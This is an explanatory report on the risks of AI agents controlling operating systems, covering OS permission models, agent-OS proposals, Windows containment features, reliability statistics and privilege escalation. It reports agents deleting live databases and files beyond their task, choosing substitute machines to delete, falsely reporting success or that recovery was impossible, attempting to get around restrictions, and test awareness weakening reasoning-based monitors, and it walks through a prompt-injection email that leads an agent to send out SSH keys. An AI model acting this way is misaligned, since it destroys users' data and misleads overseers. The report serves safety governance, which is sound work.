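# Governing the risks of giving AI agents control of operating systems

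## What does it mean for an operating system to hand control to an AI agent?

An operating system, such as Windows, macOS or Linux, is the software that shares a computer's resources among programs and controls each program's access to them. An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, chooses actions, carries them out through software tools and uses the results to decide what to do next. Over the past three years or so, developers have enabled agents to read and write files, run commands and open network connections on ordinary computers. Microsoft now builds support for agents into Windows, and some researchers want to place an agent between the user and everything else on the machine.

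An operating system applies fixed rules, so the same request from the same account gets the same answer. The language model behind an AI agent is probabilistic, so the same request can lead to different actions, and some of them will be wrong. Governing an agent that controls an operating system means deciding how much of the system's authority the agent may use and how to limit the damage when it chooses badly.

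### How an operating system handles one request

A program on a Linux machine cannot delete a file by itself. It has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) describes the system call as the only legal crossing of the boundary between programs and the kernel.

To delete a file, a program puts the number of the deletion call and the location of the file's path where the kernel will read them, then executes a special processor instruction. The processor switches into a privileged mode and jumps to a fixed entry point in the kernel. The kernel looks up the account the program runs under, follows the path to the directory that holds the file, and checks whether the account may remove entries from it. If not, the kernel returns an error code and nothing on the disk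 changes. Otherwise, the kernel removes the file's name and, once no other name or running program refers to the file, marks its space as free. The program then resumes.

The kernel checks whether the account is allowed to make the deletion, but not the reason for it. A person clearing out old drafts, a buggy script and an agent that has misread its instructions all get the same result if they use the same account. They usually do, because a program normally inherits the permissions of the account that starts it, as IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* explains for Windows.

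Other mechanisms work alongside that check. Processors provide privilege levels called rings. The kernel runs at ring 0, ordinary programs run at ring 3, and the hardware blocks certain instructions outside ring 0. An access-control list records which accounts may read, change or delete a file or other resource. The scheduler decides which program uses the processor next and for how long. Quotas cap the memory, disk space or processor time that one program can use. A sandbox gives a program less access than its user has, for instance by limiting it to one folder and blocking network connections. The permission check, the quota and the sandbox are all forms of deterministic enforcement, in which fixed code allows or blocks the same action in the same way, regardless of a model's output.

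### How an agent chooses its actions

A language model on its own cannot delete a file. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a function from a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) to a probability distribution over the next token, with no side effects. The effects come from the agent runtime, the ordinary code around the model. The runtime sends the model the user's instruction and a list of available tools, such as one that reads a file and one that runs a command. The model generates text that names a tool and its arguments. The runtime parses the text, runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input and sends the updated input back so the model can choose the next step.

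This loop runs until the model treats the task as finished, the loop reaches a limit or the system intervenes. Steinder and Franke point out that nobody knows the loop's length, cost or path in advance, because they depend on what the model chooses at each step. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting models to outside programs and data. Li and colleagues compare the list of tools to an operating system's table of system calls. They compare the MCP servers, which add tools to that list, to device drivers.

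*AgentOS* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who types "clean up my workspace". The model might first call a tool that lists the folder, then judge that three files are leftovers and call a deletion tool for each. The runtime turns each call into the system call described above, and the kernel checks that the account has the necessary right and deletes the file. Even if one of the files was the only copy of a contract, the permission check worked as its designers intended. The decision to make the request now comes from a choice the model made a moment earlier, rather than from a user's click or code that a programmer wrote beforehand.

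### Four degrees of delegation

At the first degree, the agent runs as an ordinary program with its user's permissions. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI start from a developer's command line, and according to Li and colleagues, whatever the model outputs runs with that developer's full permissions by default. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that gained over 100,000 GitHub stars within weeks in early 2026, has the same kind of access to people's calendars, messages, files and terminals. The operating system makes no special arrangements for these agents and treats them as it would a text editor. Approval prompts and sandboxes can restrict what they do, if the user or the product turns them on.

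At the second degree, the operating system provides the agent as a built-in service or gives it special facilities, such as a separate account, a register of approved tools, or a place in the taskbar or settings menu. Windows is the best-documented example.

At the third degree, an agent tunes how the machine's resources are shared. The AgentOS proposal is a partial version, since the conventional kernel would still divide the processor's time. Its central agent layer would divide the amount of text each language model can take in, the token budget, and the limited calls to outside services among the agents running at once. It would also search records of past activity for slow and repetitive sequences of actions and replace them with background services it generates. A bad choice in this role can leave a task that somebody is waiting for without the resources it needs, even if nothing is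 deleted.

At the fourth degree, which is the full AgentOS design, every request passes through an agent layer before it reaches the rest of the system.

The scale measures how much of the computer depends on an agent's choices, not how much harm one bad choice can do. For example, a coding agent started with administrator rights can do more damage to a machine than a system service that can access only one folder.

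### AgentOS, AIOS and Agent Operating Systems

Liu and colleagues published AgentOS in March 2026 in response to agents like OpenClaw. The paper objects that such agents run on systems designed for people looking at screens. Many agents work by reading pixels and simulating clicks, so they lose the structure of the underlying data and fail when an application changes its layout. Present systems also grant access to whole applications. Once an agent has that access, the system cannot reliably tell a legitimate action from one caused by prompt injection, in which the model treats text in the data it reads as an instruction.

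The proposed remedy replaces the desktop with the Single Port, one interface that accepts speech, typing and contextual signals. Icons, menus and windows become secondary. The screen stays nearly empty until the system needs to resolve an ambiguity or show something visual, such as a map.

The Agent Kernel sits behind the port and has two sides. The side facing the user turns informal requests into structured statements of intent, keeps track of the conversation and handles interruptions during long tasks. It draws on a personal knowledge graph, a store of the user's data, habits and relationships that the system updates continuously from voice logs, screen content and location. The system needs this information to work out what a request like "Book my usual flight for that conference" means. The side facing the machine splits the intent into sub-tasks, assigns them to several cooperating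 agents and sends their actions through MCP to the conventional kernel. That kernel remains underneath, with its file system, network stack and hardware drivers, but the user never sees it.

In the proposal, applications are replaced by skills, which are small, reusable automation modules that a user can create by describing them. In its example, a user describes a rule that runs whenever the finance director emails an invoice. The rule extracts the total, checks it against a budget spreadsheet and drafts a payment authorisation if the figures agree. The Agent Kernel turns the description into a stored module and can later combine it with others. Because users would accumulate many overlapping skills, the system would also need a recommender, like those that suggest films, to pick the right one for each task.

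In this design, the file deletion goes through two uncertain steps, in which a model interprets "clean up my workspace" and agents turn that interpretation into particular deletions. The conventional kernel checks the account only after that, and this step is certain. But the check blocks less than it used to, since Liu and colleagues accept that agents in AgentOS need broad access across the system. They want security to depend on what a request means rather than who is making it, with the Agent Kernel vetting intent and monitoring what flows in and out of the model. They also want sandboxes around the Agent Kernel and a way to undo its mistakes. The proposal is a research agenda, addressed largely to specialists in data mining, and it reports no working system.

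AgentOS builds on an earlier and more modest idea. In *AIOS* (2024), Mei and colleagues treated agents as applications and asked what services they would need when many of them compete for the same language model. They proposed a second kernel alongside the conventional one. An agent requests resources through AIOS system calls, which a scheduler dispatches to modules for context, memory, storage and tools. An access manager handles permissions and can involve the user. The AIOS kernel never touches the hardware directly and, like any other program, uses ordinary system calls to reach the disk or the processor. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) matches the agent scheduler to the process scheduler of a Unix-like time-sharing system, the context manager to the isolation of each program's memory, and the tool manager to file permissions.

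The names can be confusing, because AIOS schedules work *for* agents and doesn't require an agent to do the scheduling. According to the summary in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), its designers report that it makes runs faster when several agents work at once. That speed gain has no direct bearing on whether an agent deletes the right things.

In *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, Sharma and Shah (2026) assume that the model may be wrong and may be under an attacker's influence, so they build the system to prevent the model's output from ever directly causing a side effect. A reasoning plane contains the model, which proposes actions. A policy plane authorises or refuses each proposal, and refuses ambiguous ones by default. An execution plane carries out the approved actions under least privilege, the rule that each program gets only the access its task needs.

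In Sharma and Shah's design, the model would propose deleting a specific file. Fixed code would check that the proposal has a valid form, that policy allows this agent to delete files in that location, that the risk is acceptable and that the agent has not exhausted its budget. The deletion would then run in a sandbox, further code would check the outcome, and the system would record the whole episode in a log that can be added to but not altered. None of this requires a new kernel, since Sharma and Shah say that ordinary services running above Linux or Windows could do it. They list "self-improving autonomous kernels" among the things they are not proposing.

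This kind of determinism guarantees consistent decisions, but not correct ones. A rule that allows deletions anywhere in a project folder will allow a mistaken deletion there every time. Fixed code also can't always identify what a rule applies to. Sharma and Shah concede that a policy on sensitive data, for example, may depend on a probabilistic classifier to decide what counts as sensitive. The system then handles the classifier's output in a fixed way, but that output can be wrong.

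The phrase "agent operating system" covers at least two different transfers of authority. In AgentOS, the agent layer interprets every request and judges whether the intent behind it is acceptable. Sharma and Shah leave interpretation to the model but keep that judgement outside it. Which arrangement is safer is still disputed.

### What Windows and other products ship

Commercial systems are more cautious than the proposals. The earliest of the Windows features dates from October 2025, and Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes it as a preview that is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and doing so enables it for everyone who uses the device. Windows then creates a separate account for each agent and an "agent workspace", a second Windows session in which the agent can click and type while the user works in the first. The feature contains no AI of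 its own. According to Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), the first to use it was Copilot Actions, an experimental mode of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, whose actions run under the agent account instead of the user's.

A separate account lets the kernel's ordinary permission check distinguish the agent from the user, which it cannot do when a coding agent inherits its user's rights. But with the setting on, an agent can still get read and write access to six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. For many people, those folders hold most of what they would mind losing. Preview builds from December 2025 added a choice, for each agent, between always allowing access to the six folders, asking every time and never allowing it. The default is to request consent. The agent also has access to every application installed for all users, unless somebody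 restricts that access.

Windows keeps a register of agent connectors, which are MCP servers linking agents to applications and system functions. Under the default policy in Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025), the register exposes only connectors that are signed, declare the capabilities they need and can run inside containment. Developers can relax these checks for testing.

In June 2026 the company announced a more general mechanism, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). Developers list the files and network addresses an agent may reach, and Windows enforces the list while the agent runs. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes a light form that confines a single process, suited to running code a model has just written, and a heavier form that gives the agent its own session and account, with a separate desktop and clipboard. Microsoft also planned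 a stronger form, a small virtual machine isolated by hardware, because research shows models are getting better at escaping sandboxes. The same announcement covered Windows 365 for Agents, already generally available, which runs the agent on a disposable machine in the cloud instead of the user's computer.

MXC left preview on 7 October 2026, according to Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026). Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* reports that the virtual machines remain experimental. Developers can also run a container in a permissive mode that records forbidden operations without blocking them, which helps in working out what an agent needs. The most important limitation is that MXC covers only agents whose makers have built it in, and only the tasks those makers choose to isolate. In October, these agents included GitHub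 Copilot and OpenAI's Codex. Support in Claude Code was still to come, as were controls that let a company's administrators add their own limits to the developer's.

Windows has gained agents that users can see. Version 26H2 of Windows 11 adds one to the Settings application that finds and changes settings when users ask in plain language, as C5N's *Microsoft lanzó Windows 11 26H2* reports. Taskbar agents, including those from other companies, reached the last stage of public testing in April 2026 as an optional feature, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft confirms AI agents are still coming to the Windows 11 taskbar* (2026). At its Ignite conference in November, Microsoft said that Copilot would find, move, copy and rename local files on request. Vesti.bg's *Copilot става персонален и умен помощник в Windows* notes that these functions had not yet appeared on users' machines.

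Companies describe these products as much more than they currently are. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the same conference that Copilot is "the new operating system for work" and that applications are "just plugins" to it, according to ITPro's *Microsoft wants to make Copilot the 'new OS for work'*. Salesforce has used similar words about its messaging platform Slack. These claims are about where office workers will start their tasks. Copilot runs on top of Windows, and the Windows kernel still decides whether a file may be deleted. Deeper changes may follow. Pavan Davuluri, who runs the Windows division, has described new low-level support for agents that will probably affect the file system and the security model, according to GeekWire.

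### When an agent already acts as an operating system

Li and colleagues argue that the coding agents on developers' machines already do an operating system's job, so nobody needs to wait for an AgentOS. They give three criteria. First, the agent shares the host's resources, such as processes, files, memory and network connections, among several simultaneous activities, such as a main task, its sub-agents and background jobs. Second, those activities reach outside resources only through tool calls, a fixed interface that the agent controls. Third, the agent keeps state, such as notes, configuration and schedules, that persists after a session ends and affects the next one.

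A chatbot meets none of these three criteria. A program that calls tools but remembers nothing meets only the one about the fixed interface. Li and colleagues examined Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and two open agent platforms, OpenHands and AutoGPT. They judged that all five systems meet all three criteria, though some of the individual capabilities were partial or off by default.

Other software also fills the role these criteria describe. A web browser shares resources among tabs, gives web pages access only through an interface it controls, and keeps settings and stored data between visits. Few people find this alarming, partly because browser makers assume that any page may be hostile and design accordingly. Li and colleagues see this assumption as the difference between browsers and agents. Operating systems acquired their protections one at a time against particular threats, whereas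 agent developers have treated the model as a cooperative component. Of the 116 standard operating-system mechanisms the paper checks, 65 have no counterpart in the agents.

The "ring 0" in the paper's title is a figure of speech, since these agents run at the processor's ring 3 like any other program. The agent itself has only one level of privilege. The user's request, the text of a web page and the contents of a file all reach the same model, and whatever it outputs carries the user's full authority.

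### Systemic risk on one machine and on many

Systemic risk is the risk that a local fault disables a whole system or many connected systems. For agents that control operating systems, the system can be one computer or a network of computers.

On a single machine, the "system" in "systemic risk" is the computer and everything that depends on it. Liu and colleagues write that handing core control to probabilistic agents brings "significant systemic risks". In their example, an agent given a vague instruction to tidy a workspace could lose project files or corrupt the system configuration. Losing the files is a local harm, however serious, but corrupting the configuration is systemic because programs unrelated to the request stop working. The risk grows as users delegate more. A user can close a coding agent that crashes and carry on, but when every request passes through an agent layer, a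 fault in that layer affects every task.

When many machines are involved, the system is the network of computers, services and organisations that rely on one another. Steinder and Franke describe how, as applications spread from single servers to clusters, the typical failures changed from crashes and deadlocks inside one machine to broken network links and cascading failures, in which one component's fault causes others to fail. Agents add new ways for failures to spread. They send messages, move money and change records on systems that their own operating system does not control, often irreversibly. They also exchange messages in ordinary language, which can change how the receiving agent behaves.

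Machines can also fail together without passing anything between them because they share a defect, a supplier or an input. This is called a common-cause failure. For AI agents, the risk depends on how many rely on the same few models and management services. Dinheiro Vivo's *Copilot ganha ‘mãos’ no Windows e Microsoft aperta controlo financeiro dos agentes* (2026) reports that more than 50 million agents were registered by November 2026 on Agent 365, Microsoft's platform for companies to monitor and restrict their agents. The figure doesn't show how many of those agents can change anything on a computer. Central management lets a company cut off a misbehaving agent quickly, but it also means that one mistaken policy could reach every machine governed by the same service.

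## How often do agents make damaging errors?

Nobody has published a rate for the damage agents do in everyday use. The closest figure comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports safety tests of a model the company released in September. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work and simulated how Astra would have continued each one. An automated monitor raised 34 flags, about one for every 1,600 tasks, for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Most users would rarely see such a failure, but an agent takes many actions in a day, and the same agent can run on a very large number of machines.

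### Four sources of error

Agents can do damage without an attacker, and their mistakes differ from ordinary software bugs. A bug normally repeats under the same conditions. Steinder and Franke point out that debugging depends on this, because developers can replay a failure to find its cause. Some conventional bugs are intermittent, usually because of timing, but engineers treat that variation as a defect to remove, whereas it is part of how an agent works.

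A request such as "Clean up my workspace" may be ambiguous about which files count as clutter, so the model has to guess. A script's programmer makes that choice in advance. If the choice is wrong, the script deletes the same wrong files on every run, so a trial on a copy of the folder exposes the mistake. An agent may guess correctly in the trial and still delete the wrong files the next day. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) traces much of the misbehaviour of the company's coding agents to permissive readings of instructions, in which the model treats an action as allowed unless the user has clearly forbidden it.

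An agent can also be wrong about the state of the machine. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data. A script with the wrong database address would do the same damage, but it would do so every time, and anyone reading it could find and correct the address. An agent infers which database it is working on from file names, settings and earlier output, and it can reach different conclusions from nearly the same evidence.

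Sometimes an agent interprets both the request and the machine correctly but still issues the wrong command. While setting up a temporary folder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 occasionally deleted the user's home folder, where most people keep nearly all their files. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux called this "an honest mistake" and said the company had investigated "a handful of reports" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A script with the same error would delete the home folder of everyone who ran it, so its developer would soon find out.

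The last kind of error is a false report of success. In the GPT-5.6 card, the model edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, when its script had only filled in the known answer. Conventional programs can also print "done" after a failure, typically because they ignore an error code, but they do so whenever that failure occurs. An agent's closing message is generated text and can contradict an error code in the model's input. False reports deserve particular attention because they hide the other three kinds of error from the user.

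### How small error rates add up

If a task has n steps and each step succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To complete it 99% of the time, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.99% of the time (0.99^(1/100)), or fail about once in 10,000 steps.

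| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The steps in a real task are not independent. An agent that mistakes the live database for a copy at step 5 will probably get many later steps wrong too, so errors cluster in a few runs. For the same average success rate per step, this clustering leaves more runs free of errors. In the extreme case, where all the steps in a run succeed or fail together, a 99% success rate per step would mean that 99% of 100-step tasks succeed, compared with 37% if the steps were independent. But the failed runs would be much worse, because every step in them would be wrong.

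The formula also holds only if a single failed step ruins the task, and often it doesn't. If a check catches every failed step and the agent can retry once, a step fails only when both tries fail, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. The success rate per step is then 0.9999, as calculated above, which raises the success rate of the 100-step task from 37% to 99%. A check that misses one failure in ten still raises it to about 90%.

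This gain depends on the second try being independent of the first, but an agent with a false belief will usually carry it into the retry. The check also has to be reliable. Steinder and Franke cite research showing that models cannot reliably find and fix their own mistakes, which is a reason to put the check outside the model. A retry cannot restore a deleted file, so the check has to come before any destructive action.

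A low error rate can still produce many destructive actions when an agent runs on many machines. If an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of doing something destructive each time it acts, and it takes 200 actions a day on each of a million machines, then on average 200 of its 200 million daily actions will be destructive. Any one user would have about a 7% chance of suffering at least one destructive action in a year, if the errors were independent.

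The average of 200 a day holds whether or not the errors are independent, but dependent errors can cluster. A fault shared by many machines could produce thousands in one day and then none for weeks. The inputs are illustrative, because developers don't publish a rate per action. They still show how demanding the target is, since limiting this fleet to one destructive action a day would require a rate of one in 200 million.

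### What repeated tests find

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on the time a skilled person would need. In November 2025 it estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 completed tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes half the time, but reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of 27 minutes or less. If the model were equally likely to fail in every minute of work, the 80% figure would be about a third of the 50% figure, or 93 minutes. The measured gap was much wider, though METR's margins of error were also wide. Newer models can complete longer tasks. Failure in these tests usually means unfinished work rather than damage, so the results measure general reliability, not how often agents cause damage.

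A model's average score can also hide how much its results vary from one run to the next. *τ-bench*, a 2024 test in which agents serve simulated retail and airline customers, measures how often an agent completes the same task on every one of several attempts, up to eight. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) cites *τ-bench*'s finding that agents with a 60% success rate on single attempts might be consistent on only 25% of tasks. If every attempt had an independent 60% chance of success, agents would succeed eight times in a row less than 2% of the time, so they must have been dependable on some tasks and poor on others. Few benchmarks measure consistency, partly because running every task many times is expensive, as *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025) notes.

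Gupta tested agents under two more kinds of stress in 1,280 runs covering scheduling, travel booking, customer support and online shopping. Some runs reworded the request without changing its meaning, or added irrelevant details and corrections. Others introduced faults, such as timeouts and incomplete replies from a tool. Code then compared the system's final state with the state the task required, so an agent could not pass by claiming success.

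Rewording the instructions alone lowered agents' success rate, from 96.9% of runs with the original instructions to 88.1% with the more heavily altered ones. Tasks with more steps also seemed more likely to fail. Without injected faults, scheduling tasks, which took about two tool calls each, never failed, while travel tasks, which took more than five, failed in one run out of eight.

The travel results also show how agent errors differ from ordinary bugs. The agent succeeded in 87.5% of single runs and in both runs of a pair 75% of the time. If both figures come from the same pairs, the agent never failed the same task twice, whereas an ordinary bug would have made both runs fail.

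Recovery depended on the agent's design. A simple agent, which alternates between reasoning and tool calls, recovered from 38 of the 47 faults it met. A more elaborate agent, which also writes a reflection on each failure before trying again, recovered from 35 of 52. Writing these reflections made the second agent slower to recover and no more reliable. Because the samples were small (five tasks in each area and two runs per setting) and the models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, have long been superseded, the method is more useful today than the percentages.

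### What developers report

OpenAI has published unusually detailed figures on destructive actions. One of its tests plants a user's edits among the files a model has to change, and measures how often the model avoids overwriting them. GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.83. The smaller and cheaper models in the GPT-5.6 family scored 0.81 and 0.73. When the score also required completing the task correctly, GPT-5.5 and Sol both scored 0.44.

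OpenAI described Sol's avoidance score as slightly lower, but the failure rate rose from 12% to 17%. The blogger thezvi called this "a scary place to see performance going backwards" in *GPT-5.6*. Part of the drop in score may be because OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to be cautious, whereas it trained Sol to be careful without them.

Sol also took actions that users would strongly object to more often than GPT-5.5 did, both in simulations of OpenAI's internal coding work and in real internal use. OpenAI said the absolute rates remained low. It suspected that Sol's greater persistence partly explained the difference, and advised users to supervise coding agents, particularly on long tasks. In one case, a user authorised Sol to delete three named virtual machines. Sol could not find them where it looked, so it chose three others, stopped the programs running on them and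 deleted working folders. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might have been lost.

Astra, which followed in September, did better. OpenAI tested both models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and easily confused resources. Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of these tests and Astra in none. Sol's rate fell to zero when OpenAI added its standard instructions about when to stop and ask for approval. In coding tests designed to elicit false reports, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra at the highest reasoning setting.

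| What OpenAI measured | Conditions | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting a user's edits | Test with planted edits | GPT-5.5: 12% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 17% |
| Destructive actions | Adversarial workplace tests, no approval instructions | GPT-5.6 Sol: 2.9% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.0% |
| Destructive actions | Same tests, with approval instructions | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.0% |
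| Seriously objectionable behaviour of all kinds | 54,218 simulated internal coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.135% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.063% |

The percentages in the first three rows are far higher than users should expect, because OpenAI built those tests to provoke mistakes. The last row is closer to ordinary work, but it also counts behaviour such as disabling monitoring or uploading sensitive data, so the rate for deletions alone must be lower. OpenAI warns against treating that row's rate as a measure of behaviour outside the company.

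The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. The monitor relies heavily on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

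An agent that makes no damaging errors in testing may still make them often enough to matter across a large fleet. After N independent trials with no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/N, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that destructive actions happen in fewer than one in a million trials would therefore take about three million trials without one.

Anthropic's figures show a similar contrast between stress tests and ordinary use. Hugobowne's *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that Claude Mythos Preview behaved destructively in 18–25% of coding tests in which the tester had already written the start of the model's response, compared with 40–48% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of responses. The two measurements cover different behaviour, so neither can be used to calculate the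 other.

### Accidental deletions since 2025

The problem became widely known in July 2025, when an agent from Replit, an online coding platform, deleted a user's live database. The user, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with the agent and had told it to make no changes. After the deletion, the agent wrongly told him that he could not roll the database back. Lemkin tried anyway and recovered the data. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones.

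A year later, several users blamed GPT-5.6 Sol for similar losses. Matt Shumer, a technology investor, posted that it had deleted almost all the files on his Mac, and Bruno Lemos, a Brazilian developer, posted that it had damaged a live database. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes screenshots from both men and reports that Shumer had given the agent full access to his computer. A third user, Kudish, recovered his data from backups.

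OpenAI's investigation supports the reports of deleted files. Sottiaux said these deletions most often happened when users had turned on full access, with no sandbox and no second model reviewing risky commands. His explanation does not cover databases, so Lemos's account rests on his post and screenshot. In the screenshot, the agent's explanation is that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". That is plausible, but a model's account of its own error is generated text like any other and doesn't establish the cause.

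An earlier OpenAI model and another company's agent have also deleted users' files. In March 2026 a user wrote on OpenAI's developer forum that Codex, running GPT-5.4 with full access, had deleted files from the desktop and several other project folders as well as the project it was working on. A copy of the post survives as *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026). In November, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update page numbers in old lecture notes and went to lunch. Claude deleted a year of notes and his current syllabus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. In this case, the agent reported the deletion accurately.

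Other stories are less certain. In October the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a television series. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor", according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that TV4's programme director did not entirely rule out AI involvement.

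These cases show that agents sometimes destroy data by accident, but not how often. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, which sells data-security software, counts 188 cases of agents causing damage without an attacker. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many tasks agents completed without damage. Publicity also distorts the count, since a deletion is more likely to become news when the victim has a large audience. Shumer's post had 4.5 million views, according to a commentary listed in the AI Incident Database.

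### Do human administrators do any better?

People also delete the wrong things. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a code-hosting company, meant to clear a secondary database server but cleared the live one, much the same mistake that Claude Opus 5 made nine years later. GitLab lost about six hours of data because several of its backup methods had not been working.

No one knows whether agents err more often than people. A fair comparison would give both the same administrative tasks and measure what share of each one's actions were harmful. No published study appears to have done this, and OpenAI's simulations had no human control group. The answer would probably depend on the task and the person. An agent might make fewer typing errors than a tired administrator but still misjudge which of two databases matters more.

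A deletion command runs equally fast whether a person or an agent issues it. The GitLab engineer noticed the mistake within seconds, but most of the database was already gone. In April 2026 a Claude agent deleted a company's database in nine seconds, according to Tom's Hardware. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an alleged deletion by Claude Code, at a rate of more than 450 files a second. People and agents differ more in what happens between commands. A person pauses to type and read, and can notice that something looks wrong, whereas an agent can issue its next command while its user is away.

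Human administrators and agents differ more clearly in how much a mistake can affect. Companies usually give administrator rights to a few people who know the systems. An agent with full access has similar power even when it is correcting page numbers for a user who would never type a deletion command. A model's tendencies are also present wherever it runs, while an engineer's bad habit affects only the systems that engineer manages.

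Recovering deleted files depends mainly on having a working copy, rather than on whether a person or an agent deleted them. Baude got his files back through Dropbox. TV4's backup failed, so the producers have to recut the series from raw footage.

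## How does broad access lead to privilege escalation?

Privilege escalation means using authority that nobody granted for the task. On a conventional system, it usually requires a software flaw, such as a bug that lets an ordinary program run with administrator rights. An agent with wide access can escalate without any flaw in the operating system, because it already holds the user's authority and can use it for something the user never asked for.

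### Why agents get wide access

A mail program needs a user's messages and contacts but not her tax returns. Its permissions can stay narrow because a programmer decided in advance what it does. An agent's job changes with every request, so Liu and colleagues give AgentOS's agents broad access to coordinate tasks across many resources. The invoice rule needs email and a budget spreadsheet, but the next request might need neither. Users could approve each resource separately, but the model picks its steps as it goes, so nobody knows at the start which resources it will need.

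Existing products need equally broad access. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) points out that OpenClaw and similar assistants need credentials for the user's accounts, keys for paid services, local files and third-party plugins.

An access-control list can't separate the wanted uses of broad access from the unwanted ones, because it doesn't include the reason for a request. Suppose a user lets an agent read her tax return and send email because she wants it to copy one figure into a mortgage application. The same two permissions let the agent email the whole return to a stranger. Removing either permission would prevent this, but it would also stop the mortgage application. The system also checks each action against the list separately, and here the harm comes from combining two actions that are each acceptable.

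### The confused deputy

Computer scientists described this problem long before language models existed. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory.

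Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user supplied the name of the billing file. The operating system let the compiler open the billing file because the compiler had permission to write in that file's directory, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it, and the permission check worked. Hardy traces the loss to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own permission to write in the directory. The compiler had no way to tell the operating system which authority to use for a particular file. A confused deputy is a program that holds authority the person making a request lacks, and uses it on that person's behalf without anyone having decided that it should.

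Tymshare found the problem hard to patch. Blocking the name of the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. The company added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. At Hardy's last count, the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". He came to prefer capabilities, which are tokens that identify a file and grant permission to use it.

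Liu and colleagues give an example that closely fits Hardy's definition. An attacker sends an email containing an instruction to fetch the user's SSH keys, which are login credentials for other computers. The attacker has no right to read the user's files and can only put text in the inbox. When the user asks the agent to go through the inbox, the agent runtime passes the email to the model. If the model treats the attacker's text as an instruction, it calls a tool to read the keys. The kernel checks the account, finds that the user may read her own keys, and allows the read. If the agent can also send messages, the keys can leave the machine, and whoever receives them may be able to log in to every computer that accepts them.

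The compiler's code could distinguish the file name supplied by the user from the one its programmers had built in, and lacked only a way to express the difference. The agent has a further problem, because its model cannot reliably tell the user's request from the stranger's email, so a system call for choosing between authorities would leave that choice to a model that may confuse the two.

An email like this is only one way an agent's authority can be misused. A malicious extension can use that authority, the agent can pass all of it to sub-agents, or the agent can exceed its own scope to finish a task. The extent of the misuse in each case depends on the agent's internal protections.

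### Which protections coding agents have

Li and colleagues took 116 operating-system mechanisms from standard textbooks and grouped them into 19 subsystems, such as files, networking and identity. They searched the documentation and source code of five agents, as well as the research literature, for a counterpart to each mechanism. Starting from textbooks let them record protections that agents lack entirely, which a list built from known attacks could miss.

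| Verdict | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | Works essentially as it does in an operating system | 11 |
| Degraded | Exists, but protects only if the model obeys an instruction or uses the tool that contains the check | 26 |
| Missing | No counterpart found | 65 |
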